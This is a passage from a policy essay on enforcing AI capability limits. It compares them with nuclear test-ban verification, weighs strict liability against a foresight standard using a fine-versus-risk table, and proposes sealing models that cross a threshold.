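A bomb test that exceeds the treaty limit by 10 kilotons teaches the designers a little more than the treaty allowed, but it leaves nothing to confiscate, so governments could settle a slight breach by talking about it. A trained model still exists after the breach, and a thief can copy it in hours and run it with only a chip cluster. Forgiving a breach, as the treaty did, is therefore reasonable for AI only if the company also secures the model.

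The two countries also had hundreds of tests to compare over 14 years, so a pattern of cheating would have stood out from random error. A frontier developer finishes only a few major models a year, so an allowance of "one or two a year" could excuse nearly all of them.

Seismic estimates and capability tests also err in different ways. A seismic estimate could be too high or too low, and combining several independent methods could narrow the error. Z independent methods, each accurate to a factor of K, are together accurate to a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods accurate to a factor of two combine to give a factor of about 1.5. Capability tests mostly err on the low side, and adding more tests of the same kind would not correct that if they all shared the same weakness. Testers could instead deliberately hide a skill in a model and see whether their usual methods find it, much as seismologists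 calibrated a test site with explosions of known yield.

If the law includes a safety margin, a model that lands between the trigger and the forbidden level could still count as a "slight" breach, which would require a halt and a consultation but no penalty. A model beyond the forbidden level would be a serious matter even if everyone had acted honestly.

### Strict liability or reasonable foresight

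The law could punish a developer whenever its model is over the line, however careful the developer had been. This is strict liability, which American courts generally apply to companies that blast rock with explosives. The alternative is a duty of reasonable foresight, under which a developer breaks the law only if a competent developer would have foreseen that the model would cross the line.

Under strict liability a developer has to weigh the chance of crossing for itself. Suppose a legal model would be worth V = $3 billion, the project costs C = $0.5 billion, and a company that crosses the line loses the model and pays a fine F. If p is the chance of crossing, the project is worth starting when

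(1 − p)V − C − pF > 0, or p < (V − C)/(V + F)

| Fine | Highest chance of crossing at which the project still pays |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 83% |
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 19% |
| $22 billion | 10% |

The fine in the top row is the maximum under California's Senate Bill 53 for each violation of a developer's own safety framework. It would be tiny compared with the loss of the model. To make this company respect a one-in-ten limit, the penalty would have to be several times the value of the model. If testers caught only half of all breaches, the company could profitably accept twice the risk shown in each row, except where doubling it would exceed 100%.

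Strict liability would be simpler to enforce because the regulator would have to prove only that the model has the dangerous capability, not that the developer should have known. Developers would pay for better forecasts, test more often and stay well below the line without detailed instructions. But a start-up worth $1 billion cannot pay $22 billion, so the threat would restrain it less than it restrains Google. Heavy fines would also give every company a strong reason to test weakly and conceal dangerous models, which is worse than if they reported them.

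Punishing companies only for crossings they should have foreseen makes reporting safer for them, but it may excuse almost every crossing. Forecasters underestimated how well models would hack by the end of 2025, so a company whose model crossed a hacking threshold that year could truthfully have said that experts had not expected it. The 2023 complaint about virus research suggests that regulators struggle with a foresight standard even when they write it themselves. To work, the rule would need the same mandatory small training runs and fixed probability threshold as a ban on training models that are forecast to cross the line.

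It would probably be better to require any model over the line to be sealed within days, whoever was to blame, but to base punishment on fault. The company would avoid a fine if it had made the required forecast, tested on schedule and reported the result at once. American aviation has a similar rule. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they have broken the rules in the previous five years. An AI law could likewise treat a company's second unexpected crossing more severely than its first.

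The weakness of forgiving a breach is that the company can still benefit from it. The company would lose its model but keep the knowledge that its recipe works, and if the ban were conditional, it could unseal the model as soon as its safeguards satisfied the regulator. Another developer that had stayed below the line would have fallen behind by being careful. To remove that advantage, the government could keep the model sealed for a fixed period and bar the company from training anything comparable in the meantime. Six months would delay the invented company far longer than the eight days it needs to rebuild the model. The delay would also punish an honest mistake, which lawmakers would have to accept.
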